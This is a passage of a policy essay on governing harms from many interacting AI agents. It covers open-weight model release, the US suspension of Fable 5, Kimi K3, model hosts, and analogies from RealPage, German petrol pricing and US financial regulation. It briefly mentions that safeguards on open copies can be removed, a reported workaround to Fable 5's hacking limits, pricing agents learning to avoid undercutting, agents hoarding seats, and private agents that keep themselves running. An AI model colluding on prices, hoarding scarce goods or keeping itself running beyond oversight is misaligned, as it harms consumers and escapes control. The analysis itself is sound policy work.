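The new terms place a duty on every owner, but enforcing it depends on the operator. The victim of a scam cannot hold an owner responsible without knowing who the owner is, and in January an owner could stay anonymous by using a blank X account. The terms alone also do not slow a flood of posts.

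Meta let existing users stay but signalled that the arrangement was temporary, according to an internal memo cited by Axios. Agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day in October. The number of agents active each week had fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000, but the decline began soon after the launch, before Meta bought the platform, so it is weak evidence of how the new owner or its terms affected activity.

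## Open-weight models: how far duties on the original developer reach

OpenAI gained no control over existing copies of OpenClaw when it hired the program's creator. A company that releases an open-weight AI model similarly gives up control over copies of it. The company puts the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, online, so anyone can run and alter the model without the company's help.

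Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas assume a few companies run the models and can intervene, and that a powerful open-weight model makes this assumption false. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open-weight models, but the argument still deserves an answer.

### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model receives every request customers send to it. It can log the requests, suspend an account, replace the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. For example, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it could study and close ways around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

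Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses these powers over any copy that runs elsewhere, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone with a copy can run it on a private machine, pass it on and remove its safeguards. They can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

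| Duty on the developer | If only the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Can act on the results at any time | Can act on the results fully only before publication |
| Decide who may use it | Can change its mind | Cannot reverse the decision |
| Monitor use | Receives all requests | Receives only requests to its own service |
| Suspend a user | Can close the account | The user can continue with a copy |
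| Correct a fault | Replaces the model for everyone | Offers a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all access | Existing copies keep running |

Duties to test a model and to decide whether to publish it still apply in full to the developer of an open-weight model, but duties to monitor and respond cover only the copies that the developer hosts itself.

Testing before publication is more important for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't correct copies that others have already downloaded. Some useful tests for interaction harms are possible at that stage. In the naming and opinion experiments, researchers could learn how an agent would behave in a group by giving a single agent invented histories. But if a harm appears only once thousands of agents are in use, the developer will learn of it too late to fix those copies.

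A corrected version may still reach many users. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a large public repository of AI models, reports that engagement with an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Users who switch models that quickly would soon adopt the corrected version. However, engagement after release is a poor guide to how long a company keeps running a copy already built into its products.

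Some developers do little to restrain their models before release. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai had published no safety framework for it. The White House's voluntary review of leading models reportedly did not cover open ones, so a pre-release duty could have made a difference.

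Such a duty would probably work better against interaction harms than against deliberate misuse. A hacker needs only one altered copy, so a safeguard that 99% of users leave in place may prevent very little. But a shortage depends on what most agents do. If a developer trained its model to hold one seat instead of three, each owner who kept that default would free two seats for other travellers. Some owners would override it because spare options are useful, and ordinary instructions to the agent might be enough.

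### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Two events in the summer of 2026 show the difference between hosting a model and publishing it. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

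Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find too.

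On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

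Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and at first offered it only through its own service. It published the weights on 27 July, as Willison (2026) records in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3, by choice or on the Chinese government's orders, much as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5. Afterwards, neither Moonshot nor the government could recall the downloaded copies.

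The June order is strong evidence that a government can act through a company that hosts its own model. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within about a day of receiving a single letter. But such control can be clumsy when the company knows too little about its users. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so Americans lost access as well.

The order and the release of K3 don't show that restricting a closed model is pointless. Fable 5 had been back for two weeks when K3 appeared, so K3 did not fill a gap left by the order. K3 was also much weaker at the kind of task that worried the government. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its US counterpart had K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, which the testers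 ran without their usual safeguards. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The government in this dispute feared misuse of a single model rather than harm from many systems interacting, and a company could respond by removing that model. After the storm, ordinary agents running on many models held too many seats, and neither the government nor a company would have known what to remove.

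### How far behind open-weight models are

A restriction on the leading closed models delays access to a dangerous ability only until open-weight models catch up. Raschka (2026) estimated this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

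Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its list of findings *Open-weight models* an average delay of four months overall for early 2026, and six to seven months for hacking abilities in October. AISI found a delay of four to seven months on its own hacking tests. CAISI, the US institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it to be about eight months behind.

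The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of its index to private tests or hidden answers in October, the best open model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. But the company also changed which skills the index covers, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase.

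If open-weight models take a few months to catch up with the strongest models, that delay can help people who defend computer systems, because they can use the strongest models to find weaknesses first. The delay protects much less against interaction harms. The pricing agents that avoided a price war used GPT-4, and Meta's open-weight Llama models developed shared conventions in the naming game. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than either, so a seller can use one to set prices without waiting for it to match Fable 5.

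### How much of AI use they carry

In July 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that open models accounted for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August were open-weight. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how much open models are used elsewhere, because it passes customers' requests to models from many companies and so attracts people who like to compare and switch models.

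The research firm SlashData surveyed developers who add AI features to software and found that 79% use open models, compared with 71% for closed ones. But only 51% of the open-model users run those models in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less than for closed models.

These shares may not apply to agents. In the AI Agent Index, nearly all the leading agents outside China relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The index covers finished products from large companies, whereas OpenRouter's figures include developers who build their own agents.

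Suppose, though, that open-weight models ran a third of the travellers' agents after the storm. If every closed provider limited its agents to one hold and the open-weight agents still placed three, the average would be 1.67 holds per agent. About 9,000 travellers would get a seat and 1,000 would not. If a quarter of the open-weight agents kept a one-seat habit from training, 75% of all agents would place only one hold and everyone could travel. A duty that applies before a model is published could therefore make up the shortfall even if most owners overrode the trained habit.

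The same coverage would do little against a false belief that spreads through a very uneven network. In the earlier example, where 1% of the agents have 200 links and the rest have 2, making a random two-thirds of agents immune would raise the threshold only from about 0.01 to 0.03, so a false belief with an infection rate of 0.1 would persist among the others.

### Repositories as hubs

A defender of hub duties can reply that open-weight models have hubs too. Most people download the weights from a repository or pay a company that already runs the model, rather than getting the weights directly from the developer's servers.

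Hugging Face holds more than two million public models, but the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A rule requiring test results for those 200 would therefore cover about half of all downloads and exempt almost every hobbyist. Hugging Face could also refuse to list a model until someone had tested it.

A model is harder to track after the first download. Developers have made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Independent developers, many of whom compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. If the repository removed an original model because of a fault, it would also have to find the altered versions, which may have new names. Whoever altered a model may also have different legal duties from the original developer.

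A repository records that an account downloaded a file, but not whether the file ever ran or what an agent did with it. Automated software also downloads the same models repeatedly, which inflates the download counts. A repository is therefore a reasonable place to enforce duties that apply before release, but a poor place to detect a shortage or a rise in prices.

### Hosts as hubs

A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers receives the requests that the developer would have received if it had hosted the model itself. The hosting company can also suspend accounts, add filters or switch to a corrected version.

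Few customers can run large models on their own, so the companies that host them play an important role. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 49 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Even Moonshot, K3's developer, had too little computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch. Seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when the weights came out.

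Moonshot AI kept some control over these companies by contract. Under the licence published with *Kimi-K3*, a business that sells access to AI models and earns more than $20 million in twelve months, including its affiliates' earnings, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected expects nearly every cloud platform that resells models to exceed that amount. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to keep records or suspend dangerous users.

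Hosts can pass conditions on to their customers too. Databricks, a US data company, forbids customers from removing Moonshot's notices or using Kimi models to build competing models. These conditions protect Moonshot's business rather than the public, but a host could impose a limit on agents' bookings in the same way.

The licence may also give the US government more influence. According to Interconnected, former US official Peter Harrell thinks courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to block. A contract with Moonshot is more clearly a business transaction, so existing rules on trade with foreign adversaries would be easier to apply. However, this influence depends on a licence that Moonshot chose for commercial reasons. Its earlier Kimi licences only required large businesses to display the model's name.

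When several companies host a model, each also sees less of the interaction between agents than a single developer would. If seven hosts each served a seventh of K3's agents, and owners chose among them at random, two K3 agents in an exchange would be on the same host only 14% of the time. Before it published the weights, Moonshot would have seen both sides of every exchange between K3 agents.

Competition also makes it hard for hosts to set limits voluntarily. Most of the first seven providers offered K3 at the same price. A customer who disliked one host's limit on bookings could move to another and keep the same model, whereas leaving a closed provider means giving up its model. A duty on hosts would therefore have to cover most of them at once.

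It is hard to say how many companies that would involve. Mozilla's OpenRouter figures rank models, not hosts, so they don't show whether a rule for the five largest hosts would cover most of the traffic. OpenRouter might be a better target for some duties, because requests to many hosts pass through it, but a customer can avoid it by using a host directly.

Cloud companies that only rent out computers can do less to prevent these harms. They know who pays and how much computing power the customer uses, and they can end the contract. But if the customer installs the model, they do not ordinarily read the model's requests. They could cut off an agent after someone else reported a problem, but they would be unlikely to discover the problem first.

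### Models on private hardware

Some agents run on models stored on their owners' machines, so no developer or host receives the agents' requests. K3's licence also exempts companies of any size from signing an agreement if they use the model only internally.

Nobody can count this use directly, because it leaves no record with an outside company. OpenRouter's figures exclude it. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a downloaded model may never be run, or may be copied onto a thousand machines.

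Some indirect signs suggest that private use could be substantial. Half of the open models that people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had at most 406 million parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Such models mostly do simpler jobs, such as search and tagging, but more capable models are also becoming small enough to run on personal computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

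Cost and inconvenience limit private use. In the developer survey Mozilla published, 27% of respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling them. These answers suggest that many businesses will keep paying a host, especially for models as large as K3, but they can't be used to estimate how many agents run privately.

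Some harms would change little if a small share of agents ran privately. If a tenth of the travellers' agents ran privately and held three seats each, while the rest held one, the average would be 1.2 seats and everyone could still travel. But when a belief spreads from agent to agent, a few private agents with links to many others could matter much more than their number suggests.

A traveller's private agent that runs on a home computer must still use the booking system to get a seat, so the system's limit applies to it too. Duties on venues such as the booking system can therefore reach agents that duties on developers and hosts cannot. Private agents in open environments are harder to reach, including any that can pay for their own computers and keep themselves running.

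### The cost of preventing publication

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing it, so a government could forbid developers to publish their most capable models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would keep developers from losing control of the models it covers, but it would also remove benefits of open models that could help reduce the same harms.

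One benefit of open weights is outside scrutiny. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, and its own staff do some of that work. Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because a developer cannot change or retire a copy that a researcher already has. Researchers used open-weight models in both the naming game and the opinion experiments, so another team can run the same models years later. Scrutiny is still limited, however, because none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

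Open-weight models also reduce dependence on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. A business that ran K3 on its own machines would have kept it even if Moonshot had received an order like Anthropic's. Public bodies can adapt an open-weight model to local data and laws without sending that data abroad. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems can stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because criminals can change their methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

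The 113,000 models derived from Qwen's open weights have many owners, but they may share faults that Alibaba introduced in training. The owners don't need Alibaba's permission to keep running their models, but Alibaba also cannot correct those copies if someone finds a fault in the original. Each owner has to learn of the problem and fix it.

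## Pricing software and finance: two older cases

Regulators have already dealt with markets in which many firms caused harm by acting alike. American landlords took pricing advice from one software company, while German petrol stations adopted pricing software separately. In US finance, regulators have disagreed since the 2008 crisis about whether to supervise a few large firms more strictly or to regulate risky activities no matter which firms carry them out.

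### One adviser for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. It is the largest US supplier of such software, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement of the department's antitrust case against the company. One of the products at issue, AIRM, worked roughly as follows.

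1. RealPage collected private records from landlords who competed with one another, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies.
2. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a given building. Two others predicted how likely current tenants were to renew.
3. The software used these predictions and the competitors' data to recommend a rent.
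4. Special rules called guardrails could override the result. The government alleged that they tended to push rents above the competitive level.
5. The landlord accepted or rejected the recommendation, or let the software accept it automatically.

The private records matter because a landlord with empty flats normally has to guess whether the neighbours are struggling to fill theirs too. If it holds out for a high rent while the neighbours cut theirs, its flats stay empty, and that risk keeps rents down. Software that draws on the neighbours' latest leases removes much of the risk, because the landlord can hold out when the neighbours are still getting high rents.

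These allegations against RealPage never went to trial. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement, as Newsday reported. RealPage denied any wrongdoing in its own announcement.

Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, put it at an average of $70 a month for tenants whose landlords used such software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated about $25 a month. Both figures rely on an economic model of what landlords would have charged if they had set rents independently. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords with the software cut rents more readily in downturns, which suggests that part of its effect was a faster response to the market.

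### What the RealPage settlement requires

WSOC-TV reports that a North Carolina judge has since approved the settlement. The settlement sets separate terms for the software's daily operation and for the training of its models.

In daily operation, RealPage may generally use only public information and a landlord's own private data. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area.

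RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. The three existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and any future model trained on sensitive private data must not distinguish areas within the country. A model with these limits can still learn how tenants generally respond to rents, but not what a nearby landlord charged last week.

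Other terms concern the landlord's own decisions. RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and each landlord must choose its own settings for automatic acceptance. Limits on rent changes must be the same in both directions. Otherwise, the software could, for example, be allowed to raise a rent by up to 5% a month but cut it by at most 2%. A month of strong demand could then take a $2,000 rent to $2,100, and an equally weak month would lower it only to $2,058. With a 5% limit both ways, it could fall to $1,995.

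RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for private information and stop discussing pricing strategies with them at its meetings. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months.

A duty on the supplier fits this case because RealPage held records from many competing landlords and wrote the program that used them. One change to that program affects every customer, whereas a duty on landlords alone would require each of them to know what the software did with everyone else's data. The legal case was also easier to make with a common supplier, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement, and every landlord had signed one with RealPage.

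The Justice Department also sued six landlords and has announced proposed consent decrees with three of them (LivCor, Cortland and Greystar). LivCor also reached a $7 million settlement with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Action against landlords is useful even after the supplier has changed its software, because landlords who want their rivals' data could collect it another way.

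RealPage is an easier case for hub duties than most because the alleged harm comes largely from the design of one product. For the same reason, it barely meets the definition of an interaction harm. A model provider would also have less control over prices than RealPage. If a hundred landlords each built a pricing agent on the same general-purpose model, the landlords would supply the data and the instructions, and the provider would have no pricing formula to correct.

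The settlement also lets the software keep using advertised rents. Landlords' programs could therefore learn to follow one another's public prices, as the pricing agents did in the laboratory, and rents could stay high. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours stricter enforcement. It is still unknown whether rents will fall.

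### Petrol stations that adopted software separately

The German petrol market is a case for studying what happens when competitors' programs respond only to public prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which passes the prices on to consumer apps. Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records to study how the software affected margins, the difference between the pump price and the station's costs. They had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often each station changed its price, how large those changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

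Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because owners who expected higher margins might have been more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore used brand-wide adoption decisions to predict whether a station would adopt. Head offices largely make these decisions, which are therefore less likely to depend on one station's local conditions.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 9% on average, but margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor nearby. This is hard to explain if the software only cut costs or predicted demand better, because those stations should have gained from that too.

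In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. On a margin of, say, 8 cents a litre, that is about 2.2 cents, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank. The rise began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which the researchers took as a sign that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other.

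The year's delay fits learning better than another possible explanation, fast price matching. A program that matches every price cut within minutes gives a rival no reason to cut, even if the program has learned nothing, because the rival wins no customers before the match. If this were the cause, margins should have risen soon after adoption.

These stations fit the definition of an interaction harm much better than RealPage's customers do. Each station's program would have looked harmless if tested alone. But the price records don't show which software a station used, so some neighbouring stations may have had the same supplier. If so, part of the German case would resemble RealPage's, though perhaps without any sharing of private data.

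### How far a duty on one petrol supplier would reach

The finding about areas with two stations suggests that a duty on one supplier could prevent margin increases in a larger share of these areas than the supplier's share of stations, although Assad and colleagues did not test this. Suppose one supplier's software sets prices at 40% of all stations, and a new rule requires the supplier to stop its software from following rivals' price increases. Suppose also that each station it serves then behaves like one without pricing software. In an area with two stations, margins would then rise only if the rule covered neither of them. If all owners use pricing software and choose their suppliers independently, the chance of that is 0.6², or 36%, so the rule would prevent the increase in the other 64% of these areas.

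The figure would be even higher in areas with three stations. Margins there also rose only if all three adopted the software, according to the version of the study published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, so the rule would prevent the increase in 78% of them (1 − 0.6³). After the storm, the same 40% coverage ended a little over a third of the shortage. The results differ because one station that keeps undercutting can prevent high prices at all the stations nearby, whereas one restrained traveller frees only two seats.

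The calculation assumes that station owners stay with the supplier, but they would have a strong reason to leave. If a station moved to an unrestricted supplier, its margins and its neighbour's could both rise by 28%. A duty on one supplier might therefore work well for a few months and then lose most of its effect. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover all suppliers of such software, or the stations themselves.

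### What is left for enforcers

If competing programs are independent, there may be no agreement to prosecute. US and EU competition law both allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and respond to them on its own. An enforcer can still check whether the programs are independent by asking stations which software they use and whether the supplier combines their data. If stations share a supplier, the enforcer could start its investigation there.

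It can also try to change the market. Since 2011, Austria has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. A station that tries an increase at noon cannot try another until the next day, while a rival can undercut it immediately. This is an ecosystem-wide duty, since it applies to every station whatever software it uses, but it is simple, and motorists and rivals can help to check compliance.

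Since 2023, Germany's cartel office has also been able to order changes to a market after a sector inquiry, even if no company has broken the law. This power is better suited to independent pricing programs because it doesn't require proof of an agreement. But the office must first show that competition in the market has a significant and lasting malfunction, and choose a remedy that would reduce it.

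The German price records made it possible to detect the problem, and they may also have contributed to it. Motorists use the published prices to find cheap petrol, but the same prices let pricing software detect a rival's price cut within minutes. A regulator that created a similar public record for AI agents would have to consider whether the agents could use it to coordinate. It could reduce this risk by collecting prices immediately and publishing them later, but customers could then no longer use the record to compare current prices.

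### Supervising firms or regulating activities

Before 2008, regulators mostly assumed that only banks could bring down the financial system. Then the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed or nearly failed, and put much of the system in danger. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary.

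*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) describes two ways the Council can respond to risks outside banking. In the firm-based approach, it designates a company whose failure or activities could threaten US financial stability, and the Federal Reserve then supervises that company under stricter standards. In the activity-based approach, regulators set rules for every firm that engages in a risky practice, such as a type of short-term borrowing. In the terms used for AI, designation is close to a hub duty, and a rule for an activity is close to an ecosystem-wide duty.

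Kress and colleagues argue that regulating activities cannot replace supervising firms, because a firm's danger comes from how its activities combine. AIG nearly failed because its derivatives and its securities lending interacted. Bear Stearns and Lehman relied on several kinds of short-term borrowing to hold mortgage securities that they could not sell quickly. A rule against one kind of borrowing would have left the others, and firms can switch to a new kind faster than regulators can write a rule for it. Capital requirements avoid this problem because they apply to a firm's total risk.

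They also think regulators can identify dangerous firms in advance more easily than dangerous activities. Without its power to designate firms, they write, the Council would become "a glorified think tank". It cannot regulate activities itself and can only recommend rules to other agencies, which are free to refuse.

But Kress and colleagues do not want regulators to rely on designation alone. Rules for activities can address risks that arise when many firms make similar investments or manage risk in the same way, which a supervisor of one firm is badly placed to do. Such rules also stop business from moving to less regulated companies. Kress and colleagues therefore call the two approaches complementary. They argue that US agencies with separate responsibilities leave gaps between their rules, and they propose a single regulator that could set activity rules across the whole financial sector.

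Their argument supports the weak version of the objection to hub duties. A designated firm's supervisor can see how the firm's activities affect one another, but may not see how its behaviour coincides with that of hundreds of other firms.

### The Council's preference from 2012 to 2026

The Council has changed its guidance on designation several times, broadly in step with changes of administration.

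| Guidance | Where the Council starts | Requires a cost-benefit analysis before designation | Firms designated under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Individual firms | No | 4 |
| 2019 | Activities | Yes | None |
| 2023 | Either, depending on the risk | No | None |
| 2026 proposal | Activities | Yes | Not in force |

The four firms were AIG, Prudential, General Electric's finance company and MetLife. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026), none is still designated. A federal court overturned MetLife's designation, and the Council withdrew the other three designations.

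In December 2019 the Council unanimously approved guidance that put activities first, according to regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019). The Council would consider designating a firm only if regulating its activities could not adequately deal with the risk. It would also estimate how likely the firm was to get into serious trouble, and would designate it only if the benefits justified the costs. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed these conditions so that the Council could choose whichever approach suited the risk.

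The March 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would largely restore the 2019 guidance. It would also raise the threshold for Council action from a threat that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy, the standard in the 2023 policy, to one that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy itself. A new step would normally give a firm and its regulators 180 days to fix a problem before the Council began a full investigation.

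The Council gives several reasons for starting with activities. This approach lets it look for risks across the whole system, and existing regulators usually know more than it does about the products and companies they oversee. Designating one firm can also distort competition, because its rivals can sell the same product without the extra costs. This resembles the problem of the model provider whose agents alone hold one seat.

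The fund managers' trade association, ICI, supports the change. Its *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* calls the proposal a step towards more transparent and tailored regulation. ICI's members would have to meet stricter standards if the Council designated them, so they have an interest in making designation harder, but their concern about competition may still be valid.

In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), three campaign groups oppose the proposal. They argue that a recommendation other agencies can ignore is no substitute for supervision. They also consider the required forecasts unrealistic, since Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank seemed healthy shortly before they failed. They object, too, that a company's compliance costs are far easier to calculate than the benefit of avoiding a crisis.

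The last objection is strong. Suppose designating a firm would cost the economy $1 billion a year and a financial crisis would cost $5 trillion. Designation would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a crisis by more than 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small reliably, so the result of the analysis would depend mainly on its assumptions. The Council says it would use ranges where appropriate and also consider benefits it could not quantify. This helps, but it leaves the choice largely to its members' judgement.

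As far as the records of the Council's meetings show, the proposal has not taken effect, so the 2023 guidance appears to remain in force. The comment period closed on 14 May. On 15 July, staff summarised the comments and the Council said it would continue working towards a final version, according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026). The official account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), records votes on the budget and the minutes on 29 September but none on the guidance.

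A future Council could reverse the new guidance again, but a law would be harder to undo. The U.S. Congress' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2026) would require the Council to consider alternatives before it designates a firm. The House has passed the bill, and the Senate sent it to a committee in February 2026.

These changes have made less practical difference than the dispute suggests. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who review the Council, covers December 2019 to July 2024, which includes both the 2019 and the 2023 guidance. In that time the Council selected no company for designation, and its designations committee never met, although the committee's charter required quarterly meetings. The Council made all four of its designations in 2013 and 2014,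 according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Because regulators have not used this power for over a decade, there is little evidence of how well it would work.

### The run on money funds in March 2020

Kress and colleagues note that by 2019 the Council had used its power over activities only once. In 2012 it recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, choose one of three reforms for money market funds. These funds lend investors' cash for short periods and let investors withdraw it at any time. The SEC adopted its own, milder rules in 2014.

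The pandemic tested those rules in March 2020. *Overview of Recent Events and Potential Reform Options for Money Market Funds*, a report by senior US regulators (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 2020), describes the run on money market funds that month. In two weeks, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of the assets, from the funds that lend to companies and banks and are open to outside institutional investors. The Council had designated none of these funds, and the run did not start with the failure of any single fund.

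One of the 2014 rules probably made the run worse. It let a fund charge investors for withdrawing money, or suspend withdrawals, if the share of its assets that it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30%. The SEC meant this to slow runs, but investors could see the share falling and had a reason to withdraw before it reached 30%.

Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $40 million is easy to turn into cash. If it pays departing investors from that $40 million, withdrawals of *x* million reduce the share that is easy to turn into cash to (40 − *x*)/(100 − *x*), which reaches 30% when *x* is about 14.3. An investor who thinks that others are about to withdraw 15% of the fund should therefore try to leave first, even if every loan the fund has made is sound. If many investors reason this way, their withdrawals cause the run they fear.

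This closely resembles the storm example, in which each agent held extra seats because it expected others to do the same. Designating a few large funds would have covered only part of the market, and even strict supervision of those funds would not have removed investors' reason to leave the others. But the episode is also poor evidence for relying on activity rules, because an existing rule for the whole activity gave investors another reason to run.

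The Federal Reserve, a central institution, stopped the run by announcing on 18 March that it would lend to banks that bought assets from the funds. Withdrawals soon slowed. The Fed did not need to know which fund would run out of cash first, because its offer made it less risky for investors to be the last to leave any of them. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the 30% limit and restrictions on withdrawals.

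### Clearing houses as shared venues

The Council can designate payment, clearing and settlement systems, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, as well as designating firms and recommending rules for activities. When two firms trade a financial contract, a clearing house can become the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. It then has records of both sides and can demand collateral from either. It can also see when many of its members hold the same risky position, which no member can see from its own records. The closest equivalent to these systems in AI is a shared venue.

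The Council designated eight such systems in 2012, and unlike the four companies, they have kept their designation. This is some evidence that regulators find it easier to agree on duties for shared infrastructure than for individual competitors, perhaps because the whole market depends on the infrastructure and nobody can complain that a rival escaped the same duty.

Kress and colleagues suggest that activity rules could use clearing houses and exchanges to manage risks that arise from relationships between firms. For example, a regulator might require all firms that trade a certain contract to use a clearing house, which would then monitor the trades. An AI regulator could similarly require agents to make certain bookings through a system that enforces one hold per traveller.

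Clearing houses can also worsen a crisis. When prices swing, they demand more collateral from many members at once, and in March 2020 those members had to find cash when almost everyone else needed it too. Each demand protected the clearing house, but together they increased the strain on the market. Moltbook's operator caused a smaller problem of this kind when it told every agent to check in more often. A duty on a venue therefore needs to cover the effects of the venue's own rules.

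### What financial supervisors have that AI regulators mostly lack

Financial supervisors have far more information than any regulator of AI agents. Banks and funds must report their assets, debts and large exposures in standard forms, and examiners can demand records and question staff. The figures for March 2020 are available partly because US money funds report to the SEC. A regulator that wanted to know how many agents were holding train seats would have no such reports. Before choosing between duties on hubs and duties on activities, it might need to require basic reporting on both.

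Capital rules have no close equivalent in AI either. A bank that funds itself with more of its owners' money can absorb losses from causes that nobody predicted, including the behaviour of other banks. A model provider's capital would not absorb the losses if its customers' agents hoarded seats or raised prices, because those losses would fall on travellers and shoppers. Spare capacity in a booking system might serve a similar purpose, but each market where agents compete would need its own.

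The Federal Reserve can create money and lend it to solvent institutions until a panic ends, as it did in March 2020. But neither an AI regulator nor any other authority can create thousands of train seats on the night of a storm, so preventing the shortage beforehand matters more.

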